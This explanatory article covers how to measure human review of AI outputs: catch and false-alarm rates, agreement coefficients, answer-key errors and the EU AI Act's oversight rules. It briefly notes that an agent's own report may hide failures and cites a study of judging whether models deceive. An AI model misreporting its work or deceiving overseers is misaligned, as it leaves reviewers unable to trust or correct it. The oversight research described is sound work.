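# Measuring the reliability of human checks on AI outputs

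## What does a human check on an AI output do, and which numbers describe it?

In a human check on an AI output, a person looks at the output, such as a label, a figure copied out of a document, a score or a draft, and then accepts, rejects or changes it. Such checks are part of what regulators and researchers call human oversight. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), defines oversight as the active involvement of at least one human operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. People usually add a check because they expect it to remove errors, but a reviewer can also add errors by "correcting" outputs that were right. The value of a check therefore depends on both the errors it removes and the errors it adds, and both have to be measured.

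### One reviewer and 1,000 fields

Suppose a language model has read a stack of invoices and filled in 1,000 fields: dates, totals, tax numbers and so on. A reviewer opens each invoice next to the model's entry and either accepts the entry or types in another. Suppose also that somebody already holds the right answer to every field. Researchers call such a set of trusted answers a *reference standard*. Few real projects have a complete one, which accounts for much of the difficulty in measuring reviewers, but it makes the definitions easy:

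- The *AI error rate*, q, is the share of entries that are wrong before anyone checks them.
- The *catch rate*, s, is the share of wrong entries that the reviewer rejects or changes.
- The *false-alarm rate*, f, is the share of correct entries that the reviewer rejects or changes.
- The *override rate* is the share of all entries that the reviewer rejects or changes, rightly or wrongly.
- The *remaining error rate* is the share of entries that are wrong after review, whoever made the mistake.

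The last two follow from the first three. A share q of the entries starts out wrong and the reviewer misses a fraction 1 − s of those, so q(1 − s) survive. A share 1 − q starts out correct and the reviewer disturbs a fraction f of those, which adds (1 − q)f. If the reviewer properly repairs every error caught, and if every false alarm spoils a correct entry, then:

remaining error rate = q(1 − s) + (1 − q)f

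override rate = qs + (1 − q)f

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer with a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 1% checks the outputs of two models, one wrong in 10% of fields and the other in 1%.

| Out of 1,000 fields | q = 10% | q = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong before review | 100 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 70 | 7 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 3 |
| Correct entries spoiled | 9 | 9.9 |
| Wrong after review | 39 | 12.9 |
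| Entries overridden | 79 | 16.9 |

Review cuts the weaker model's errors from 100 to 39. When the same person reviews the better model's output equally well, errors rise from 10 to about 13, so the company would have had cleaner data without the review. This happens because the 1% false-alarm rate applies to 990 correct entries, while the 70% catch rate applies to only 10 wrong ones.

Review breaks even when the errors it removes equal the errors it adds:

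qs = (1 − q)f, or equivalently q = f / (s + f)

For this reviewer the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 1.4%, or 14 wrong fields in 1,000. Below that rate, the check adds more errors than it removes. Raising the catch rate to 100% lowers the break-even point only to about 1.0%, whereas halving the false-alarm rate, f, lowers it to about 0.7%. So once a model is accurate, reducing false alarms can matter more than catching more errors. Yet f is easier to forget than the catch rate. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists false alarms among the known failures of oversight. People with too little trust in a system, or too much confidence in themselves, override accurate outputs.

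The override rate is the only one of the five numbers that an organisation can get directly from its logs, and it is a poor guide to the others. At q = 10%, the reviewer above overrides 7.9% of entries and leaves 39 errors. Someone who overrode entries at random at the same rate would catch about 8 of the 100 errors, spoil about 71 correct entries and leave 163 wrong.

Either assumption behind the formula can fail. A reviewer may notice a wrong total but replace it with another wrong total, or query a correct entry and then put the same value back. If r is the share of caught errors that end up right and h is the share of false alarms that end up wrong, the remaining error rate is q(1 − sr) + (1 − q)fh. With q = 10%, r = 90% and h = 100%, the reviewer leaves 46 errors per 1,000 entries instead of 39. In some workflows the reviewer can only accept or reject entries, and rejected entries are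 dropped. Of 1,000 entries, 921 then go through, 30 of them wrong, for an error rate of about 3.3%. The other 79 fields are left missing, including nine that the model had right.

The formula also gives every error the same weight. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a spoiled entry, the break-even point falls from 1.4% to about 0.3%, and reviewing the better model's output becomes worthwhile. The formula assumes that s and f stay fixed when q changes, but reviewers may not behave that way.

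### Noticing, judging and repairing

A single catch rate does not show which step of a check failed. Suppose a model records a €1,480 invoice as €1,840. The reviewer may never compare the two figures. They may notice the mismatch but accept it, perhaps assuming that the higher figure includes tax. Or they may reject the entry but type €1,408 as the correction. These failures to notice, judge and repair need different remedies. A better screen layout, for example, will do little for a reviewer who misunderstands how the invoices treat tax.

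The catch rate, as defined here, is the share of errors a reviewer notices multiplied by the share of those the reviewer judges correctly. A reviewer who notices 80% of errors and correctly judges 87.5% of those has a catch rate of 70%. The next step is repair, represented by r. A false alarm is mostly a failure of judgement, because the reviewer noticed something odd about a correct entry and wrongly concluded that it was an error.

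Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the work similarly in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They treat monitoring as signal detection, psychologists' model of picking a signal out of noise. Monitoring requires that the relevant information be available and that the person detect it and interpret it correctly. Successful intervention also requires that the person have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and that a workable action exist in the situation. Availability comes before anything the reviewer does. If the screen shows €1,840 without the invoice, the catch rate for that field will be close to zero however careful the reviewer is, and it would be a mistake to blame them.

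### What counts as one output

The invoice example has a clear unit, the field. Other kinds of output fit the formula less well, or require more care in defining what q is a share of.

Labels are the simplest kind of output. When there are only two, such as "spam" and "not spam", rejecting one means choosing the other, so the two assumptions about repair hold automatically. A more common problem is that competent people disagree about which label is right, which puts the reference standard in doubt.

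When a model extracts values from a document, it can also leave something out. On a fixed form, a blank counts as an entry, and it is wrong if the document contains the value. Reviewers will probably catch fewer wrong blanks than wrong values, because checking a blank means searching the whole document, while checking a filled field means finding one place in it. A single catch rate for both would therefore be misleading. Omissions from an open-ended list are a bigger problem because they have no row, so a row-by-row review misses them and they never enter q or s. Suppose a model has to list every side effect that a set of trial reports mentions, and it returns 1,000 entries but overlooks another 50. With the error rates from the first example, a reviewer who checks each row leaves 39 wrong entries and all 50 omissions uncorrected.

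The error rate for long drafts depends on whether errors are counted per claim or per draft. If a report makes 40 factual claims, each with an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 33% of such reports contain at least one error. Both figures are correct error rates for the same model, so anyone quoting q has to say which is meant. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that long text and code may also have no single right answer to check against.

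Their main worry is agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than a person can review them, and its own report may hide failures. Many agents ask the user to approve actions as they go. Mitchell and colleagues call the result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They also cite evidence that experienced developers assume an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. Their position paper gathers other people's findings, which support the claim that such checks are hard, but it doesn't estimate s. A reviewer may also catch an error too late to repair it, for example after the agent has deleted a file or sent a payment. In the formula, r for that action is then zero.

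### Why the numbers are needed

Human judgements correct individual outputs, but they also affect training and evaluation. Developers commonly train language models on human feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a loop in which poor oversight feeds back into training. A reviewer who approves a plausible error may be teaching the next model to make it. Checking errors also distort test scores. If human checking leaves 3.9% of a test's answer key wrong, as in the first example, a model that answers every question correctly will score 96.1%.

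Law is the other reason. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for "high-risk" systems, including certain uses in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. The European Commission's *Article 14*, in the text consolidated to 27 July 2026, says that providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people in charge of oversight must be in a position to:

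- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse it;
- stop the system.

Article 14 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces) before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it treats the requirement as disproportionate. The article sets no other number that bears on how well people check, such as a minimum catch rate or a maximum for false alarms or remaining errors.

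These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated on 21 October 2026, lists two start dates for the high-risk rules: 2 December 2027 for the uses in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as those in Annex I. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026, postponed the rules to these dates but did not change the wording of Article 14. Lawmakers chose the delay partly because the technical standards were late.

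As of October 2026, no harmonised European standard set out how a company should test its reviewers. The only one that existed covered quality management. One would expect to find a numerical test in such a standard, because the Act presumes that a system complies if it meets one. A standard on human oversight is being drafted. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of that draft, has a clause headed "Testing for automation bias" and was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a separate draft of international guidance on human oversight, was open for comment until 16 February 2026.

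*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes the methods available to companies and regulators in the meantime, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. A checklist can establish that an override button exists, but estimating s and f requires something closer to an experiment.

It is also unclear whether Article 14 would cover the invoice reviewer. In *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 research seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the oversight duties do not cover systems meant only for a "preparatory task", and lists how to interpret that exception among the open questions. Extracting figures from documents for someone else's decision could plausibly count as such a task.

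### What would make a check effective

Article 14 leaves "effectively" undefined, and Sterz and colleagues try to supply a meaning. They start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button does not count, and neither does a correction that the organisation ignores by default.
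- *Epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would help. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- *Self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it through, which includes being able to keep paying attention. Watching a fleet of self-driving cars may be so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- *Fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk.

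They argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions. For the invoice reviewer, the four conditions are that the typed correction reaches the database, the invoice is on the screen, the reviewer stays attentive until field 1,000, and the reviewer cares more about finding errors than about clearing the queue.

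The conditions are more useful for diagnosing a low catch rate than for predicting one. Sterz and colleagues say that a person is effective if and only if all four hold, but the conditions contain words like "sufficient" and "suitable". The catch rate therefore has to be measured, because if a reviewer who seems to meet all four conditions still misses 30% of errors, one can always reply that the reviewer's knowledge was not sufficient after all.

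Gaube and colleagues, whose paper shares two authors with the earlier one, include results in their definition of oversight, judging it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They describe three levels of ambition. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, a person identifies bad outputs and decides whether to override them. *Synergy* requires appropriate reliance, up to the point where person and system together do better than either alone. Synergy is a stricter test than the break-even condition, which compares review only with the unreviewed model. If the invoice reviewer would have made 30 mistakes typing in all 1,000 fields by hand, a review that leaves 39 mistakes is better than the model alone but worse than the person alone.

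They also separate real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which developers or others watch the system's aggregate behavior and retrain or redesign it. The distinction matters for measurement because q is an aggregate. A reviewer working through one invoice at a time cannot easily notice that the model's error rate has drifted from 10% to 1%, past the point at which the review began to do harm. The paper applies its framework as a template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In hiring, it exposed a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This is evidence that the template helps people think through a design, but it does not test whether the resulting oversight catches more errors.

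The legal working group in the seminar report by Langer and colleagues concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a value judgement, which legal criteria alone cannot supply. The report's proposed measures include how well people detect and override erroneous outputs, how long they take to resolve a problem, and how the AI system performs with and without oversight. For the invoices, the last measure compares q with the remaining error rate.

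## How much do reviewers disagree, and what does an agreement score show?

Measuring a catch rate or a false-alarm rate requires a reference standard, which most projects lack. They can instead give the same outputs to two people and compare their verdicts. An *agreement coefficient* summarizes that comparison in one number, which researchers often cite as evidence that a human check is sound.

Suppose two reviewers, working separately, go through the same 1,000 AI outputs and flag the ones they believe are wrong:

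| | B flags | B accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| A accepts | 30 | 920 | 950 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The simplest coefficient, *percent agreement*, is the share of outputs with matching verdicts, here (20 + 920) / 1,000, or 94%. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the 920 outputs that neither reviewer flagged. Of the 80 that at least one reviewer flagged, both flagged only 20.

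Two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time even if they flag different things. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this in 1960, now known as *Cohen's kappa*:

kappa = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each reviewer kept their own flagging rate but flagged independently of the other. Here each reviewer flags 5%, so Pe = 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Observed agreement is 3.5 percentage points above that baseline, out of a possible 9.5, so kappa is about 0.37. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the baseline, and a negative value means agreement below it.

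People call Pe "chance agreement", though nobody supposes that the reviewers flag at random. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, point out that this baseline comes from a model of how people would label items if the agreement of interest were absent, rather than from observation. Different coefficients use different models.

### Larger groups, missing ratings and ordered scales

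Cohen's kappa works for two reviewers who each put every item in one category. In 1971, Joseph Fleiss extended the approach to more than two reviewers. *Fleiss' kappa* starts with the share of reviewer pairs that agree on each item. If two of three reviewers flag an output, for example, one of the three pairs agrees. Po is the average of these shares over all items. To calculate Pe, Fleiss pooled all the ratings, squared each category's share and added up the squares, as William Scott had done for two reviewers in 1955. Every item needs the same number of ratings.

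*Krippendorff's alpha*, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is built on disagreement:

alpha = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average distance between two ratings of the same item, and De is the average distance between two ratings drawn from the whole pool. The analyst chooses how to measure distance, so on a five-point scale a 4 against a 5 can count as less disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Alpha can also be calculated when some ratings are missing. An item that only two of five reviewers rated still counts, but an item with a single rating is dropped because there is nothing to compare it with. The derivation by Menzner and Leidner shows that alpha for two reviewers approaches Scott's version of kappa, which uses the pooled baseline. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, instead equates it with Cohen's kappa.

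The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed *AC1* in 2001. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, gives the full argument for it. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different baseline. With k categories, where p is the pooled share of ratings in each category:

Pe = [sum of p(1 − p) over all categories] / (k − 1)

For the two reviewers above, Pe is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) / 0.905, or about 0.93.

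| Coefficient | Reviewers | Missing ratings | Ordered scales | Value for the 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Two, or averaged over pairs | No | No | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | No | With weights | 0.37 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | No | No | 0.37 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Yes | Yes | 0.37 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Yes | As AC2 | 0.93 |

The weights for ordered scales come from a second paper by Cohen, published in 1968. On a five-point scale, a one-point gap counts as a quarter of the worst possible disagreement with linear weights, and a sixteenth with quadratic weights. For continuous scores, James recommends the intraclass correlation coefficient, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items. Ordinary correlation is a poor substitute because two reviewers' scores correlate perfectly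 even if one reviewer scores every item exactly ten points lower than the other.

### The prevalence paradox

The two reviewers have a kappa of 0.37 mainly because flags are rare. If both had flagged the same 470 outputs and each had flagged another 30 alone, percent agreement would still be 94%, but Pe would drop to 0.5 and kappa would rise to 0.88. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) made this *prevalence paradox* well known, along with a smaller oddity, that kappa can rise when two reviewers' flagging rates differ more. If A flagged 80 outputs and B flagged 20 of those 80, agreement would again be 94%, but Cohen's kappa would rise slightly to 0.38, while Scott's version, which pools the two reviewers' flagging rates, would stay at 0.37.

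When people check fairly accurate AI output, they can agree on most items and still have a low kappa. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two people rated legal reasoning that a model had extracted from court judgments. On one rating scale, they gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet weighted kappa was −0.11.

Gwet's analysis shows how strongly the effect depends on the AI error rate, q. Take two reviewers who each have a catch rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and who make their mistakes independently. Gwet's equations then give:

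| AI error rate | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. If a company switches to a model that makes fewer errors, kappa between its reviewers can fall sharply even though they check as well as before, so kappas from projects with different error rates are not comparable.

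Still, the kappa of 0.14 in the bottom row does reflect how little anyone can rely on a single flag, even though it is a misleading measure of the reviewers' skill. At an AI error rate of 1%, each reviewer flags 59 outputs per 1,000, and about 50 of those are false alarms. When one reviewer flags an output, the other also flags it only about one time in five.

### Which coefficient to prefer

Gwet justifies AC1 with a simple model in which a reviewer is certain and right on some items and guesses at random on the rest. Gwet argues that an agreement should count as chance only if at least one of the reviewers guessed. Nobody can see which verdicts were guesses, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the verdicts are spread across the categories. If 95% of verdicts are "accept", few of them can have been guesses, so the correction for chance is small.

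Gwet describes two raters who classify 125 people as having or lacking a trait. They agree on 94.4% of them, yet Scott's coefficient is −0.03, which Gwet calls the opposite of what intuition suggests. All 118 of their agreements were positives, and whenever one rater thought the trait was absent, the other thought it was present. The low score is therefore not absurd for someone who needs to know whether these raters can recognise a negative case.

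Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, make the fullest case against AC1. They note that, for two categories, its baseline 2p(1 − p) is the rate at which two unrelated raters would be expected to *disagree*. When one verdict dominates, that rate is close to zero, so AC1 can be close to 1 even if the raters' verdicts are unrelated. They also reject Gwet's claim that AC1 is less biased than kappa, because Gwet measured the bias against a "true" value defined within AC1's own model.

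If the two reviewers each flagged 50 of the 1,000 outputs and their flags were unrelated, kappa would be 0 and AC1 about 0.90. If they each flagged 50 but never the same one, AC1 would still be 0.89. Complete overlap would give an AC1 of 1, so the actual value of 0.93 falls within a narrow range.

A reviewer who approves everything is a more practical worry. If reviewer A accepts all 1,000 outputs and reviewer B flags 50, kappa is 0, because A's verdicts don't help predict B's, while AC1 is 0.95. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), in which pairs of people checked the output of an AI pipeline, reports a kappa of 0.000 on subsets where one person gave every item the most common verdict. It attributes this to the kappa paradox and interprets the high AC1 values as strong reliability. That person may have been right about every item, but someone who had stopped looking would have produced the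 same figures.

Kappa is therefore more informative than AC1 for checks on AI outputs, where errors are usually rare and the purpose is to flag them, provided that nobody reads it as a measure of skill. However, Menzner and Leidner cite simulations in which AC1 often varied less from sample to sample than kappa-type coefficients. AC1 also stays defined when both reviewers give every item the same single verdict, whereas kappa is undefined in that case, as *ragR* (2026) notes. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient in advance, reporting at least one other, and never picking whichever looks best afterwards. Printing the four cells of the table settles most arguments about which coefficient to use, since readers can then calculate any of them.

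### Why words such as "substantial" mislead

Many papers describe a coefficient with a word from a scale that J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* mentions that Landis and Koch acknowledged the cut-offs were arbitrary. On this scale, the two reviewers' agreement on the 1,000 outputs is "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. Kappa for the equally skilled reviewers in the table of error rates falls from "almost perfect" to "slight" as the AI improves.

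Landis and Koch devised their verbal labels, such as "substantial", for kappa. Vach and Gerke argue that nobody should apply them to AC1, which usually comes out higher than kappa and often much higher. Researchers have done so since at least 2013, when Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, including Gwet, published *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses. A later example is *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a video benchmark for which a second person repeated the quality-control decisions, most of which were "acceptable". AC1 ranged from 0.78 for surgery videos, with 83% agreement, to 0.95 for sports videos, and the paper calls this "substantial to near-perfect" agreement by Landis and Koch's guidelines. These figures don't show how often the two people picked out the same unacceptable items, which are what quality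 control is meant to find.

A one-word label also leaves out sampling error. When flags are rare, kappa depends on the few items that somebody flagged, here 80. The usual large-sample formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.24 to 0.49 around the kappa of 0.37. With the same proportions in a sample of 200 outputs, the interval would be about 0.09 to 0.65, or from "slight" to "substantial".

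### Extraction and marked passages

All these coefficients need a count of the items that neither reviewer marked, but sometimes there is no such count. If two reviewers mark incorrect passages in an AI-written summary, or list side effects that a model failed to extract, the number of places where both found no error depends on how one divides the text.

A common solution is *pairwise F1*. Treat one reviewer's marks as if they were the answer key. *Precision* is the share of the other reviewer's marks that match the key, *recall* is the share of the key's marks that the other reviewer found, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). With d marks in common, and b and c marks that only one or the other reviewer made, this simplifies to:

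F1 = 2d / (2d + b + c)

Calculating F1 doesn't require either reviewer to be right, and swapping their roles gives the same score. For the 1,000 outputs, F1 is 40 / 100, or 0.40.

Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, showed that Cohen's kappa approaches F1 as the number of joint "no error" verdicts grows without limit. It converges quickly. Kappa is 0.37 with 920 such verdicts and would already be 0.397 with 9,920. So F1 needs no separate correction for chance as long as the possible places for an error vastly outnumber the marks. When those places are few and countable, as on a form with fixed fields, ordinary kappa is the better choice.

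The researchers tried the measure on full-body MRI scans of 84 children. Two radiologists found 249 distinct lesions between them and agreed on 173, which gave a value of 0.82. When the researchers asked only whether each child had any lesion, kappa rose to 0.92, because radiologists who had found different lesions in the same child now counted as agreeing. Agreement scores rise for the same reason when reviewers of long AI drafts record only whether a draft contains an error.

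Even when blanks can be counted, treating shared blanks as agreement can inflate the score. In an example from Menzner and Leidner, three people tag biased sentences using a list of 31 types of bias. For one sentence, two of the three chose no type in common, yet they matched on 26 of the 31 yes-or-no decisions (84%) because both had left the other 26 types unticked. Adding irrelevant types to the list would raise the figure further.

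On marked passages, agreement can be very low. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, hired 124 crowd workers to mark errors in short hotel descriptions that a language model had written from longer source texts. Workers labelled each error as incorrect, misleading or impossible to check, and two of them covered each description. The study scored agreement both strictly, requiring the same error type, and loosely, requiring only that the marked passages overlap:

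| Source texts | Errors marked by each group | F1, same passage and type | F1, overlap only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 176 and 154 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| Shorter | 144 and 161 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Even on the looser score, roughly two-thirds of the marks didn't overlap with any mark from the other worker. The descriptions were only a sentence or so long, so some overlaps were probably luck. Trained staff would presumably do better than these workers, only 24% of whom passed the study's attention checks despite three pilot rounds and a bonus for passing. Company experts then looked at 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers marked a fact as an error when they couldn't quickly find it in the source. This over-marking was worse with longer sources, where agreement was, if anything, higher.

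### Agreement is not correctness

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 invoice fields, and 60 come from one misreading of how the invoices treat tax. Two reviewers who share the misreading will both accept those 60. If they catch the other 40 and raise no false alarms, they agree on every field and kappa is 1, even though their catch rate is 40%. James describes agreement as evidence that people apply a scheme consistently (reliability), not that they apply it correctly (validity). Oversimplified instructions can raise agreement while making the answers worse, and so can tight deadlines that push everyone towards the same superficial judgement.

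Shared mistakes also end up in reference standards. Many projects build a standard by having two people label each item and then settling their disagreements, a step called *adjudication*, through discussion or a third person. *Move Fast and Mend Things* used discussion. Because only disagreements get a second look, an error that both people made becomes part of the standard.

Unanimous verdicts might still be more trustworthy than split ones. Shi, Christ and colleagues tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (October 2026), as part of a larger study of how people and AI systems can combine their judgements. Crowd workers answered the kinds of questions that come up when people oversee AI, such as whether a model was being deceptive or an agent's plan was unsafe. Each committee had three workers, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. Without AI help,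 committees were right on 62.5% of 3,957 questions.

The researchers measured how well agreement predicted a correct answer using *AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Here, AUROC is the probability that a committee agreed more strongly on a randomly chosen question it got right than on a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. A perfect predictor scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.5. Agreement within the human committees scored 0.64. By the same measure, the confidence ratings that two AI models gave their own answers scored 0.73 and 0.68.

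For example, the AUROC would be 0.64 if committees were unanimous on 70% of the questions they got right and 42% of those they got wrong. If they got 62.5% of all questions right, about 26% of their unanimous answers would be wrong, and re-checking only the split votes would miss all of those errors.

The figure probably understates how well agreement in a larger group could predict mistakes. Three people can produce only a few levels of agreement, so many comparisons end in ties, which pull AUROC towards 0.5. The researchers also chose tasks that both people and models find hard. On easier tasks, where most mistakes are isolated slips, a split vote might be a much better sign of a mistake.

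### Slips, unclear instructions and real ambiguity

Reviewers may disagree because one of them misread a figure, because the instructions don't say whether a total includes tax, or because the item has two defensible answers. A low agreement score doesn't distinguish between these causes, so it doesn't show who, if anyone, is at fault. A second look can catch a misreading, and rewriting the instructions can make them clearer, but neither will do much when an item has two defensible answers.

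The pattern of disagreement can help identify its cause. A slip should usually disappear when the same person judges the item again without seeing their earlier verdict. Unclear instructions tend to produce clusters of disagreement, such as one category that accounts for most of the disputes or one reviewer who is consistently stricter than the others. Menzner and Leidner note that instructions typically need several drafts, with a trial round of labelling before each revision. Some disagreement usually remains even then. In *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026), two of the researchers independently classified 178 mistakes in peer reviews as errors of fact or of judgement. They presumably knew their own definition well, and their kappa was 0.70. If the two categories were equally common, that would mean they disagreed on about 27 of the 178.

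In 2022 the computational linguist Barbara Plank coined the term *human label variation* for cases where people choose different labels and more than one is plausible. Much of the research uses natural language inference, in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) reviews this work. In one dataset, 100 people labelled each pair of sentences, so that the spread of answers could serve as the reference standard.

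A spread of answers mixes plausible readings with mistakes. In 2024, Leon Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed a procedure called VariErr to separate the two. Four experts labelled 500 sentence pairs and wrote a reason for every label. In a second round, they saw everyone's labels and reasons and judged whether each reason was valid. A label counted as an error if the people who had given it no longer accepted their own reasons for it, and otherwise as variation. For each pair, the experts gave reasons for an average of 1.76 of the three possible labels.

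The method catches slips well because people readily disown them. It is worse at catching lasting misunderstandings, since someone who misunderstood the task will probably endorse the same reason twice. It also takes two rounds of expert time. Zuo and colleagues tried to save that time by having language models write and judge the reasons. The models produced explanations for nearly all three labels on every pair, which suggests that an argument for a label is poor evidence that the label is plausible.

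Ambiguity also distorts individual reviewers' error rates, because an answer key with one answer per item counts every other answer as wrong. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 invoice fields can be read in two ways, and the key happens to match the model on all 20. A reviewer who prefers the other reading half the time will raise 10 "false alarms" without making a mistake. Among 990 correct entries, that is a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the rate at which checking the better model's output did more harm than good.

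## How do individual reviewers' errors differ, and how are they measured without a perfect answer key?

An agreement score doesn't show which reviewer was wrong. Comparing reviewers' errors requires an *error profile* for each reviewer, a table showing how often they gave each possible answer for each true answer. If the only verdicts are "accept" and "reject", the profile reduces to the catch rate and the false-alarm rate. With five possible labels, the table has 25 cells and might show that a reviewer often labels complaints as questions but never the reverse.

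Overall accuracy hides all of this. Suppose two people each check 1,000 invoice fields, of which the model got 100 wrong. Reviewer A catches 70 of the errors and spoils 9 correct entries. Reviewer B catches 97 and spoils 36. If they repair every error they catch, both leave 39 wrong fields:

| Fields still wrong after review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions: accepted a blank although the invoice gives the value | 24 | 1 |
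| Wrong values: accepted a figure from the wrong place | 6 | 2 |
| Misread definitions: took tax off a correct total | 0 | 32 |
| Slips of entry: mistyped a correct entry | 9 | 4 |
| Total | 39 | 39 |

One more sentence in the instructions might remove 32 of B's errors, but it wouldn't help A, who needs to search the invoices for missing values. B's tax errors also all lower the totals, so a company that adds up its invoices will get too low a figure, whereas typing slips partly cancel out. The tie between A and B depends on the AI error rate. If the AI got only 1% of fields wrong and both reviewers kept their catch and false-alarm rates, A would leave about 13 errors per 1,000 fields and B about 40.

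The categories in the table resemble those in *Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017), a review of how often people make mistakes when copying data out of medical studies. The review distinguishes inaccurate values from omissions and poor selection, and separates both from misinterpretation, such as confusing a standard deviation with a standard error. Slips belong in their own row because the reviewer knew the right answer. Reviewers can also catch some types of error more often than others. In *EduPanel* (2026), an experiment with teaching videos, experts caught 51% of planted false positives and 40% of planted false negatives.

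A detailed profile needs a lot of data. A reviewer who catches 7 out of 10 errors has a catch rate of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. If the model is accurate, 1,000 fields may contain only 10 errors, too few to estimate even one catch rate well, let alone four.

### How people build an answer key

Usually, two people review each item independently, and an adjudicator resolves their disagreements. When the answers matter more or are harder to establish, a project may use a panel, often for only part of the material. *VGGSounder* (2025), a benchmark of what can be seen and heard in videos, collected five independent annotations per item for a trusted subset.

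Researchers often measure errors against an imperfect reference standard. Mathes and colleagues describe one study whose standard was two independent extractions, checked again against the original review. Another used a single extraction that an experienced statistician had verified. A third, *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews*, compared two other teams' reviews with the researchers' own review of eight hip-replacement trials, which they treated as correct. Depending on the outcome and the review, the teams' figures were inaccurate 8% to 17% of the time, but the teams had selected different data 8% to 42% of the time. Some of those selections may have been as defensible as the researchers' own, so the error rate may partly measure differences of opinion.

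More mistakes survive adjudication when the two people tend to get the same fields wrong. Suppose each of them gets 5% of fields wrong. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on 0.25% of fields, but if half of each person's mistakes are on fields the other also gets wrong, that rises to 2.5%.

Even a small error rate in the key can badly distort a reviewer's score when the model is accurate. For example, suppose a reviewer who makes no mistakes checks 1,000 fields, 10 of which the model got wrong. If the key is wrong on 10 of the fields the model got right, the reviewer will seem to have missed 10 of 20 errors.

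### What audits of disagreements have found

When an answer key is imperfect, it makes sense to re-examine the items where it differs from the checked answers and find out why. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (Sercombe, Bryant and Wilson, 2025) compared a model's extractions from 20 health studies in two systematic reviews with those of human reviewers. The model was right and the human wrong on 14 fields (3.25% of the total) in the first review and 4 fields (1.16%) in the second.

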